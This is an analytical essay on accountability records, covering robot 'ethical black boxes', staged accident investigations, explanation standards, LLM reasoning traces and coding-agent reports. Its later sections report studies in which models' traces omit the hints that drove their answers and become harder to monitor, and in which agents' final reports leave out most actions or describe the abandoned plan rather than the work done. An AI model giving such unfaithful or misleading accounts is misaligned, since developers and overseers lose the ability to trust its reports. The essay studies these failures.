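*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains a first draft of a standard for the recorder. The draft suggests recording different kinds of data at different rates.

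| Data | Suggested rate |
|---|---|
| Motor positions and short-range sensor readings | Every 2 seconds |
| Camera images | Every 10 seconds or less often |
| A user's commands and the robot's replies | Whenever they occur |

The recorder can also store sound, the battery level, the state of the Wi-Fi connection, and each decision the robot's software makes, along with a reason for it. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

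One sample record, from a small wheeled robot, contains the time, the battery level, the angles of two wheels, the readings of eight infrared sensors and the entry "0020:obstacle detected". According to a note beside the entry, the robot was turning left to avoid something on its right. The note is not part of the record, and manufacturers choose their own decision codes, so an investigator would need the manufacturer's list to learn what 0020 meant.

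Under the draft standard, a whole fall could happen between two sensor readings, because a person can fall in less than two seconds. Most of the fields are also optional, presumably because robots have different parts. The optional fields include the decision and its reason, so a recorder could meet the standard without storing why the robot did anything.

A modern flight recorder stores more than 1,000 kinds of measurement and typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours. A care robot's recorder would store much less about the machine but could store more about people. Cockpit microphones record a crew at work, whereas the robot's camera and microphones would record someone at home and any visitors.

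The recorder also differs from an explanation given to the user. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues hoped that the same data would let a robot answer "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge that the robot would then have to read its own log, which breaks the one-way rule. A second copy of the data would probably solve this, but making one account serve both users and investigators is harder. A robot can fit an explanation to the person who asks, but nobody knows in advance who will read the log or what they will need to find out.

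### Rose's fall

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) invented an accident to show how investigators might use a log. Rose, an elderly woman, lives with a care robot in a retirement complex. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor. The robot should have called for help, but a paramedic sees it moving aimlessly between the living room and the kitchen.

Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipping, but nothing after that. The log does not record her fall, but it shows that the robot's connection to the hub that links the devices in her home had been dropping out for 24 hours, including when she fell, and that data from its camera and other sensors were faulty. The cleaner mentions that she wipes the robot all over with disinfectant every week, as the retirement complex requires. The investigators conclude that the disinfectant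 has almost certainly damaged the sensors.

Establishing this required both the log and the cleaner's account, because the log showed that the sensors were failing but contained nothing about disinfectant, while the cleaner knew about the disinfectant but had noticed nothing unusual about the robot. A real investigator would presumably also test the sensors, since the timing could be a coincidence.

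The investigators then work out which facts caused which by asking whether the outcome would have been different without each one. Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet, but wearing it would not have brought help, because it sent its signal through the same faulty hub. The robot also needed the hub to call for help, so it could not have called even if it had detected the fall.

The log shows that the robot had asked aloud several times for help with its connection. Rose was the only person likely to hear this, and she probably did not understand it. The investigators recommend adding a backup connection and having the robot report connection faults to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose. This is a matter of recipient design, because the message was accurate but reached someone who could not act on it.

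### Staging the accident

Winfield and his co-authors made up Rose's case, so they decided what the log would show and what each witness would remember. To find out whether real investigators could manage as well, Jirotka and Winfield's research project, RoboTIPS, staged the accident with a robot called Pepper. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes a pilot in April 2022 in a mock flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Five male colleagues played the parts, so Rose became Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole story, and the others learned of the accident as it happened.

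Two investigators from Oxford arrived knowing nothing about the accident. They examined the flat, the robot and its log, and interviewed all five people. They correctly worked out the part the robot had played, although some of the testimony was unreliable. Winfield did not publish their detailed findings, to avoid spoiling a repeat with new volunteers. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that in July 2022 two other investigators, an expert on accidents and an expert on robot safety, also got the robot's part right.

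### An exoskeleton that lost power

The project published much more about an accident it staged in February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse worker, Paul, who wears a powered frame that helps his arms lift boxes. He and his supervisor, Mike, get into a scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says that Paul pushed him with the machine's strength, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice. A box falls on his face, and he says afterwards that the exoskeleton stopped him from raising his hands to protect himself.

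In the second accident, all the log's readings dropped to zero when Paul was hurt, which the investigators took as clear evidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. Paul's manager had suggested that Paul was upset after the scuffle and made a wrong movement. Without the log, the investigators might well have accepted this explanation. M. C. Elish, who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure that was not entirely in his control.

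The zeros could also have meant that the recorder had failed. The investigators later recommended a regular signal, or "heartbeat", to show that the robot was on and working. Without one, other evidence could help to rule out a faulty recorder. Paul said that his arms would not move, and in the script the paramedic cannot move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton is so stiff. The log also did not show why the power had gone, which was because the organisers had disconnected it as part of the scenario.

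The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that he had not. But because of an unplanned fault, the recorder had stored nothing from the sensors that detect activity in the wearer's muscles. Those readings might have shown that Paul tensed his arms, but they could hardly have shown whether he was attacking Mike or trying to keep his balance. Paul said that Mike had been trying to unbalance him.

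Some early proposals promised more than this. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a record of a robot's ethical reasoning would let investigators discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That may be possible when an explicit rule produces the decision and the recorder stores the rule. The exoskeleton made very few decisions of its own, and the dispute between Paul and Mike was about what Paul had done.

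The two investigators also found the log hard to read. They had no exoskeleton expert with them and wanted a tool that could plot the data or play it back. They later thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. But they also saw a danger in reading it first, because a log is persuasive yet records only part of what happened. An investigator who had already seen in the log that the exoskeleton's arms did not move might have listened less carefully to Mike.

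These exercises show that investigators can use such a log, but not how much it helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without a log. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had helped write the 2020 proposal, so he already knew how the method was meant to work.

### What the project takes from Suchman

In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues apply Suchman's view of plans to safety. They treat ethical principles and safety guidelines as plans, which people have to interpret and which can't make an encounter safe by themselves. Whether an encounter is safe depends on what the robot and the people around it do in that particular situation.

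In Rose's case, for example, the cleaner followed exactly the instructions she was given. They were sensible for preventing infection, but in that flat, following them disabled the machine that was supposed to detect a fall. A check on whether everyone had followed the rules would have missed the problem.

Webb and colleagues expect two runs of an identical scenario to produce different recorder data, because people respond to a robot differently each time. They also do not want investigators to take the robot's account at face value. They think the recorder improves safety only as part of an investigation in which people compare its data with other evidence. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes the data as another form of witness testimony. The comparison is useful because a recorder can miss things, as a witness can, but it is limited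 because a witness can also answer questions that nobody had thought of before the accident.

Air accident investigators combined recorders with interviews long before anyone applied Suchman's ideas to robots, so the project did not need her work for that. Her work is more useful for deciding where to look, because it draws attention to ordinary routines, such as cleaning, that designers may not connect with the robot.

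### A surveillance system with an ethics board

A recorder keeps evidence in case somebody needs it, but the sociologist Daniel Neyland studied a project that tried to make a surveillance system accountable partly by destroying evidence. *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System* describes his fieldwork with the engineers, who were developing software for cameras at airports and a railway. The project had about €2.8 million in European Union funding and promised to show operators less video and delete most video automatically, without new algorithms.

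The software looked for abandoned luggage, people in forbidden areas and people moving the wrong way. It would send an alert for luggage if, for example, a person and a bag had been more than two metres apart for over a minute and the bag had not moved. To protect passengers' privacy, the designers replaced the usual bank of screens with a list of text alerts. An operator could click on an alert to see a few seconds of video.

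The operators and their managers complained that a picture of a bag was not enough, because it did not show who had left the bag or where that person had gone. So the engineers added a program that searched other cameras for the person's likely route, which meant showing operators more video and using more data about passengers' movements. The original alerts had kept the promise to show less, but they left out the circumstances that operators used to decide whether a bag was suspicious.

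Tests at the sites also showed that the alerts could be wrong. The software repeatedly mistook glare on shiny airport floors for abandoned luggage, and the engineers had to change the code. They had acknowledged that their algorithms needed to "learn" to work at each site, and Neyland thought this learning consisted of such changes. These changes raised the question of how much an algorithm could change before it counted as new.

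Deletion was also complicated, because most ordinary methods leave traces of the data or only remove users' access to it. The engineers planned for the system to overwrite, every 24 hours, everything that operators had marked as irrelevant, and to produce a log as proof for data protection officers. But the system would be reporting on its own success, so an officer who wanted to be sure would have to search the disks for data that should have been deleted.

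Neyland reported to an ethics board that included a Member of the European Parliament, data protection officials, academics and civil liberties campaigners. He explained how the system interpreted video of a station or an airport, and the board used his explanations to question the engineers. One question was whether the system profiled people. The engineers then made sure that nobody could load a person's measurements in advance, and that the system deleted such measurements along with the video. Here, a detailed account of how the system worked helped outsiders hold its makers answerable. Keeping the account accurate took continual effort because the system kept changing. A board member also asked how Neyland could remain impartial when he worked so closely with the engineers.

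The two projects have conflicting aims. Deleting video after a day protects the privacy of the thousands of passengers who did nothing of interest, but if an operator dismisses an alert by mistake, an investigator who arrives two days later may have nothing to examine. A care robot's recorder raises the same conflict in one person's home.

### Grading transparency for different people

Winfield also chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022. It distinguishes five groups of people who need to understand an autonomous system: users, the general public and bystanders, bodies that certify safety, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers in legal proceedings. A system gets a separate score from 0 to 5 for each group. The levels for users are roughly as follows.

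| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Accessible information about how the system behaves, such as a manual |
| 2 | Interactive material, such as a simulation, for learning how it behaves |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it has just done |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation |

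If Rose's robot came with a clear manual, it would score 1 for users, since nothing in the story suggests that she could practise with a simulation or ask the robot questions. It would score higher for investigators, because the levels for investigators depend on what a system records, and her robot kept a day of data and a list of its actions. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

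The scores measure what a manufacturer provides, not whether it works for a particular person. Adding a button that answers "why?" would raise the robot's score for users to 3, but Rose might still not have understood an answer about her home hub.

### Whether explanations shift the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that when a system explains its decisions, it can become harder to hold someone answerable for them, though people often assume the opposite. The paper is about systems that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, and produce a reason afterwards.

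They start from the idea that we blame people for acting on bad reasons. A system that gives reasons may seem to have acted on them, and so to have intended the result. It may also seem more capable, and people tend to blame those they think could have prevented a harm. The system could then attract blame that belongs to the company that built it.

Explanations can also shift blame to the person affected. If a bank's software reports that an applicant would have got a loan with more collateral, the explanation implies that she could have changed the outcome, though she may have no way of getting more collateral. Designers choose what the explanation mentions, so they can add to this shift by leaving out their own part.

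Rose's bracelet is a good test of this second claim. Suppose the robot could explain itself and told her it had received no alarm because she was not wearing her bracelet. She would probably blame herself. It would be true that the robot had received no alarm and that she was not wearing the bracelet, but the bracelet would not have worked anyway, because the designers had sent every alarm through one hub. The investigators found this out only by asking what would have happened if she had worn it.

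The evidence for the claim about blaming machines is weaker. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed algorithms for harm, including one in which they blamed algorithms that made bail decisions about as much as human judges. But this happened whether or not the algorithms explained themselves, so it does not show that explanations add to the blame. Lima and colleagues base that claim on separate findings about how people judge intention and ability. A direct test would describe the same harmful decision with and without an explanation, and ask people how much they blamed the machine, its designers and the person affected.

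Lim and Dey's study of the phone application that got someone's location wrong is a partial test. Learning how the application worked made some participants more forgiving and others harsher, so explanations can reduce or increase blame. The participants were judging the application, though, and might also have blamed its designers if the researchers had asked, since people can blame a machine without excusing the company behind it.

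In the exoskeleton case, a technical record helped shift attention from the worker towards the design. The investigators recommended a safety mechanism to prevent a power failure from locking the exoskeleton while it was carrying a load. They got this far because they kept asking questions after learning that the power had failed, whereas an explanation addressed to Paul could have stopped at the power failure.

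A robot's log starts when somebody switches the robot on, so it doesn't record choices the designers have already made, such as sending every alarm through one hub. Lima and colleagues propose that organisations also record the human decisions made while they commission, build and use a system. They favour systems whose workings people can follow directly over systems that produce a reason afterwards, and they want binding regulation so that designers cannot avoid responsibility.

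Accident investigators may not be the right people to assign that responsibility. In aviation, investigators normally work separately from anyone seeking to punish or sue, so that witnesses will speak openly. Winfield and Jirotka want robot investigations to learn from this model, but they also expect the recorder to help establish who was responsible. A manufacturer that expects its logs to be used in court has a reason to record as little as it can, particularly if the standard makes recording the robot's decisions optional.

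### What had been adopted by 2026

Recorders are already common in road vehicles, and a technical standard for them dates from 2004, but access to their data is less settled. After fatal crashes involving automated cars, American investigators needed the manufacturers' help to get data from the companies' own recorders.

For social robots, UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* set out Winfield's proposal that the law should require a standard recorder in every robot. The 2022 draft was a request for comments and covered only the data and their format. RoboTIPS tested recorders on research robots and one company's exoskeleton, but these trials are still far from a legal requirement for every robot on sale.

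The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It does not specify a format like the one in the draft standard, and a care robot that fetches drinks and gives reminders may not count as high-risk. IEEE 7001 is a published standard, but manufacturers do not have to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

Someone also has to read the recorder's data. In 2020 Britain had specialist investigators for aircraft and for healthcare, but none for social robots. Winfield and his co-authors doubted that the regulators of care homes and workplaces had the expertise. Without it, the family of someone like Rose would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. Even basic incident reporting was still only a demand in early 2025. In *AI and why we should all be worried*, Winfield (2025) welcomed a call by an international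 conference in Paris for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which he had lobbied for.

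## Language models that show their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a user can often read an account at once, whereas accident investigators read a robot's log after the event. The account is in ordinary sentences and needs no decoding, but this also makes it easy to read more into the text than is there, as people did in the 1960s with ELIZA, a much simpler program.

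### What ELIZA's users contributed

People often call Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA the first chatbot. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines.

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) compares the program to a foreigner who knows little English but has a good ear. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and sounds sympathetic by asking how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

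In the paper's sample conversation, a user invents a motive for the program, telling it that it is not very aggressive but doesn't want her to notice this. The program swaps the pronouns and asks what makes her think so. Later she types the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. It had found no keyword in "Bullies", so the reply that looks most perceptive in the conversation was a sentence it had stored earlier for such cases.

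Weizenbaum called the knowledge and insight that users credited to the program "the speaker's contribution". He wanted programs to reveal their misunderstandings so that people could supply what was missing. In a later paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he argued that neither people nor machines understand completely, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. A misunderstanding matters little when someone is chatting to pass the time, but it may do serious harm when someone is asking about the dose of a medicine.

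Weizenbaum's test of understanding was whether a program could draw valid conclusions from what people told it. Current language models often can, so users are right to credit them with far more understanding than ELIZA. Users still need a way to tell when a model has made a mistake, and the reasoning it displays might provide one.

### What users see

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. Writing the trace helps the model solve hard problems, but the trace can be tedious to read. In one trace for a calculus problem, the model returns several times to a condition it has already checked, then writes several lines about how to format the answer.

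Some models, such as DeepSeek R1, let users read the whole reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary. In other cases, users see only the answer.

A summary of a model's reasoning saves time, but the person or model that writes it decides what to leave out. If the model switched between two answers and the summary gives only the argument for the final one, the user misses a useful sign of uncertainty. Reasoning traces also differ from the displays that researchers designed for operators of uncrewed vehicles. Traces give many reasons, but a user may have to search through pages of them to find any sign of how certain the answer is.

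### Whether the trace reports what produced the answer

An account is faithful if it describes what produced the behaviour. A reasoning trace can contain a valid argument for a correct answer and still be unfaithful, because something else may have produced the answer.

Researchers usually cannot tell from outside what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning trace mentions it. The score is the share of switched answers whose traces mention the hint. Models do not always answer the same way twice, so a careful test also allows for answers that would have changed anyway.

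Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the model had used it, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

The test counts only answers that a hint has swayed, and most questions contain no hint, so the result does not mean that three quarters of ordinary traces are false. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave an argument each time. In their 2025 results, a small model contradicted itself in this way 13 per cent of the time, while the best reasoning models did so well under 1 per cent of the time.

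Ordinary users give models hints, often without meaning to. Suppose a user writes that she thinks the answer is C and asks the model to check. The model agrees and gives reasons for C in its reasoning trace, without mentioning her suggestion. She will probably take this as independent confirmation, when the model may only have repeated her guess and added reasons for it.

Training may make traces more useful. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed them, and monitoring improved in every case. They measured how well the trace predicts the output, which is weaker than faithfulness in the strict sense because a trace can predict an output without causing it.

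Models may also come to rely less on the trace. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. A user who sees a short trace therefore can't assume that it contains most of what produced the answer.

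### Judging answers with and without the reasoning

Even a faithful trace helps only if people can use it. Palod and colleagues tested whether they can, using physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited high school graduates, who would know the vocabulary but could rarely solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

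The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each saw the answer with the full trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote both kinds of explanation from the question and the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
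|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument in favour | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Other figures in the paper imply slightly different rates. By these figures, people accepted 53 per cent of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone and 55 per cent when they saw the trace, while their acceptance of right answers rose from 61 to 76 per cent.

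Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their results only partly support this for traces. The trace evidently helped people recognise right answers, though it did not help them catch wrong ones. Acceptance of right answers rose by about 15 percentage points while acceptance of wrong ones hardly changed, whereas mere persuasion would have raised both. People with the trace were also as accurate overall as people with arguments for and against.

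The conclusion fits the one-sided explanation better, because people who saw that explanation accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. The increase was still larger for right answers.

The differences are also small for the size of the study. Each acceptance rate rests on about a hundred judgements, so chance could produce a gap of up to about 14 points between two conditions. Participants accepted more right answers when they saw the trace, and that rise is just outside this range. They accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but that drop, from 54 to 47 per cent, is well within it. The paper reports no significance tests for these results. Showing both sides is a sensible idea that deserves a larger trial.

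People's sense of having understood the model gives clearer evidence of a problem. After each judgement, the researchers asked people whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes 83 per cent of the time for the one-sided explanation and 57 per cent for the full trace. Yet the one-sided explanation contained no information about how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer, because another model had written it without access to the trace. ELIZA's users made a similar mistake when they took its fluent replies for insight.

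People accepted 87 per cent of the answers whose traces they called helpful, compared with 36 per cent of those whose traces they called unhelpful. This difference may not be due to persuasion, because people rated each trace after deciding about the answer, and someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it.

As in the convoy experiments, the frequent errors may have made people read more carefully than they would in ordinary use.

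### Errors planted in the reasoning

Weizenbaum proposed experiments that would gradually degrade ELIZA's performance to find the point at which people stopped believing in it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, did something similar with a modern model's reasoning. They had the model write step-by-step reasoning for moral judgements about everyday situations, each with a picture and a short description. They then altered some of the reasoning by removing an important step, introducing a contradiction, or adding a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

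Each of 800 people read one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69 per cent of the examples with contradictions, 66 per cent of those with invented details, and only 39 per cent of those with missing steps. They also flagged 16 per cent of the examples that the researchers had left free of errors, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

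Missing steps are hard to notice because nothing on the page marks the gap. They were the most common type of error in the unaltered reasoning of six models. But no account can include everything, as Garfinkel's students found when they tried to write down all that the speakers in a short conversation had taken for granted. A reader therefore needs to know which omissions matter. If a model approves of someone taking food from a shared fridge and does not mention the name on the box, only a reader who has seen the name can tell that the reasoning left out something important.

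Using another model as a checker did not solve this problem. When Park and colleagues gave six models the same task, the models detected 30 to 68 per cent of missing steps and 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions. A prompt specifically about missing steps raised detection of these to 90 per cent, but the checker then wrongly flagged half of the sound examples.

People also reported errors more often when the researchers rewrote the reasoning with cautious words such as "might" (50 per cent of examples) than with confident ones such as "definitely" (41 per cent). These averages seem to include examples without errors, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms with the confident wording. Trust hardly changed, so a survey of trust alone would not have shown the difference, as it would not have with the convoy displays.

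People who missed an error in the model's reasoning rated their trust in the model at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, about the same as the 3.2 from people who had read sound reasoning. Those who reported an error gave it 2.0. Park and colleagues warn that such reasoning can foster blind trust, but even the higher scores are below the middle of the scale, so these participants were fairly sceptical. Trust was closely correlated with agreement with the model's verdict, and people who agreed were less likely to report an error. Some may have stopped looking for errors because they liked the verdict, and others may have rejected it because they found one, but the study can't show which came first.

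Asking people whether there was an error probably helped, since it prompted them to look for one. Someone who reads a model's reasoning at work gets no such prompt. The experiment also used moral questions, on which people can reasonably disagree with the benchmark's answer, and the results may differ for a calculation or a legal reference.

### How to lay the reasoning out

A better format might make errors in a model's reasoning easier to find. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats, using arithmetic problems, factual questions and logic puzzles. They kept only problems that the model, GPT-5, had answered correctly in all six formats, and planted one error in some of the reasoning. Fifty people recruited through university classes looked for the errors and chose the format they liked best.

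| Format | Chose it as favourite | False alarms on sound reasoning | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Several attempts, showing one that gave the majority answer | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then this problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

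The favourite format, with a plan at the start, did much worse than plain steps. People who read it found little more than half of the planted errors and raised more than twice as many false alarms. When the researchers asked which format best supported critical evaluation, people most often chose the series of smaller problems. This format did help people find errors, but it also produced the most false alarms. Preference was a similarly poor guide in the research on displays for vehicle operators.

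A plan makes reasoning look organised, but the reader then has to check both that the plan is sound and that the solution follows it. This may explain the result, though the experiment did not test this explanation. In every format, people also disagreed about which step mattered most. Their agreement was between 0.11 and 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement, so headings and numbered stages apparently did not show them where to look.

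These figures give a rough ranking at best. Each person gave one judgement per format in the error task, so the difference in false alarms probably reflects only a few answers. The test was also not the same for every format, because in the factual questions the researchers could plant errors cleanly only in the series of smaller problems and the template. The gap between plain steps and a plan in locating errors is large enough to take more seriously.

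Lim and colleagues argue that designers should choose a format by the judgements it helps people make, not only by its accuracy or faithfulness. The same format can help with one judgement and hinder another. A plan may suit someone who wants to know roughly how a model approached a problem, but someone who has to sign off the answer would probably do better with plain steps.

### Useful explanations and true ones

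In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) draw on Dourish to argue that people come to understand a system by using it. Most research instead treats an explanation as something inside the model that designers have to extract and display. On the paper's account, a system is explainable if people can predict what it will do, change something and see the effect, coordinate with each other around it, and correct misunderstandings. A fluent paragraph of reasons may not let them do any of these things.

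They illustrate the argument with an invented clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. Staff use a simple score:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Abnormal heart recording | +1 |
| Raised troponin (a protein that shows heart damage) | +1 |
| Over 65 | +0.5 |
| Clear cause unrelated to the heart | −1 |

A patient with two or more points gets a same-day appointment. A nurse enters an abnormal heart recording and an age over 65, which make 1.5 points, so the patient waits. A blood test then shows raised troponin, which brings the total to 2.5. When the doctor asks why the decision changed, the nurse names the heart recording and the troponin. The doctor can check this in her head and see that the decision would reverse if the troponin result were wrong.

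Later the clinic adds a chatbot, which recommends the appointment and gives sensible reasons. The doctor asks what it would recommend if the troponin alone were normal. The chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture, but that it would still lean towards the appointment. This is more explanation than she got from the score, but it gives her nothing definite to check.

In another of their examples, people in a waiting room are confused and arguing because a screen calls ticket numbers out of order. An AI assistant displays a message saying that it has prioritized urgent cases and listing medical factors, but people keep arguing. Then a clerk announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that the normal order will resume with ticket 10, and people sit down. She hasn't explained how the assistant works, but they know what will happen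 next and what to do if they feel worse.

Pafla and colleagues accept that the assistant might have made the same announcement if it had had more information, such as a camera in the waiting room and news of the accident. But they say that more information helps only if it lets the system take part in organising the queue. They also accept that a large model could become explainable if designers gave users something stable to inspect and change, such as an editable record of its intermediate results.

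The harder objection is that an explanation also has to be true. Suppose a software fault had made the screen skip numbers, and the clerk had invented the bus accident. People would have sat down just as quickly, and nobody would have reported the fault. The false explanation would have succeeded if judged by what people could do at that moment. Pafla and colleagues could answer that it would fail later, when no casualties arrived, since they want people to be able to hold the process to account as it unfolds. But false accounts can last. The students who questioned a counsellor answering at random found ways to make sense of every reply.

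The clinic's score is useful partly because it is true, since an extra point does change the decision. It therefore does not separate usefulness from truth either. If the clinic displayed the score while a language model secretly made the decisions, staff could still use the score to discuss and predict those decisions, but they would be misled whenever the model departed from it. Pafla and colleagues themselves note that models' stated reasons can be unfaithful. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) makes the related legal and political argument that AI must not be improved at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

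Which parts of an explanation must be true depends on how the person will use it. The patients needed a true account of who would go next, but not of how the software worked. A student can check each step of a model's proof herself, so it matters little whether the model found the proof that way. A manager who reads that a model ranked an applicant low for lack of experience is in a weaker position. The applicant may lack experience, but something else, such as her age, may still have decided the ranking, and the text would not show this.

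The manager could change the age on the application, submit it again and see whether the ranking moved. Researchers do the same kind of test when they add a hint to a question, and the clinic's staff do it when they change one entry in the score. The doctor would also have learned more by running the chatbot again with a normal troponin result than by asking it to predict its own behaviour. A designer could make this easy by adding a button that repeats a request with one fact changed and shows both answers side by side.

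This approach can mislead if the user makes only one comparison, because answers vary from one run to the next. The user also has to suspect the right fact, whereas researchers know which hint they planted. Another run is often impractical when a coding agent has spent hours on a task.

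## Coding agents that write their own reports

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands. A developer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug in how a program handles dates, and it works alone for minutes or hours. She often does something else meanwhile, then reads a short message from the agent about what it changed and whether the tests pass. She can also inspect the changed code, but the code does not show what the agent tried, skipped or checked.

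### Plan, log and report

A session leaves three records. The plan is what the agent says it will do, in prose or in a task list, and the agent may add to it along the way. The log lists the agent's tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command. The report is the agent's final message to the developer.

The language model writes the plan and the report. The software that runs the model's tool calls writes the log, much as a care robot's recorder stores data whether or not the robot explains itself. The model chooses the actions but does not control how the log describes them, so researchers can check the plan and the report against the log.

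Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the three records in 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 tool calls to test Suchman's view that people improvise and afterwards describe what they did as following a plan. The sessions come from a public collection described in *SWE-chat* (2026). Open-source developers contribute to the collection by installing a tool that records their work with agents. About 83 per cent of the sessions used one product, Claude Code.

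### Measuring the differences

The researchers sorted planned steps, logged actions and the report's claims into six types, including reading, writing (which covers editing) and executing commands. They could then compare the records as sequences.

Suppose an agent plans to read the date code, edit it and run the tests. It reads the code, runs the tests to see which one fails, and then makes two edits. In its report it writes that it read the code, edited it and ran the tests.

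| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, execute, write, write |
| Report | read, write, execute |

Divergence measures how far the work departed from the plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ number of steps in the plan

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both records in the same order, even if other steps come between them. Here the LCS is 2 (read and write, or read and execute), so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

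Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

The three claims match the read, the test run and one of the edits. One action in four is missing, so omission is 1/4.

The repair index measures whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. "Repair" here means smoothing over a departure from the plan, not correcting a misunderstanding.

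repair index = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ number of claims in the report

The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the index is (3 − 2)/3 = +1/3. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

Each claim in this report is true on its own, but the developer would conclude that the tests ran on the finished code, when in fact they ran before either edit. This problem shows up in the repair index but not in the omission score.

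### What the sessions showed

Average omission was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each report by itself and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log. They describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log.

Both results largely reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. If each claim matched a different action, the report would mention 7 per cent of the log, and a perfect reading of it would score about 0.13. The method also makes reports look less complete because each claim can match only one action, so "updated all the tests" counts once even if the agent edited ten files. The researchers also used only the last message of each session,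 although a developer may have made several requests and received a report on each.

Agents often departed from their plans, and left an average of 28 per cent of their stated steps undone. Their reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. Among the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair index was zero, and 39 per cent of sessions had a positive index. But the index rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. When agents abandoned most of a plan, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work.

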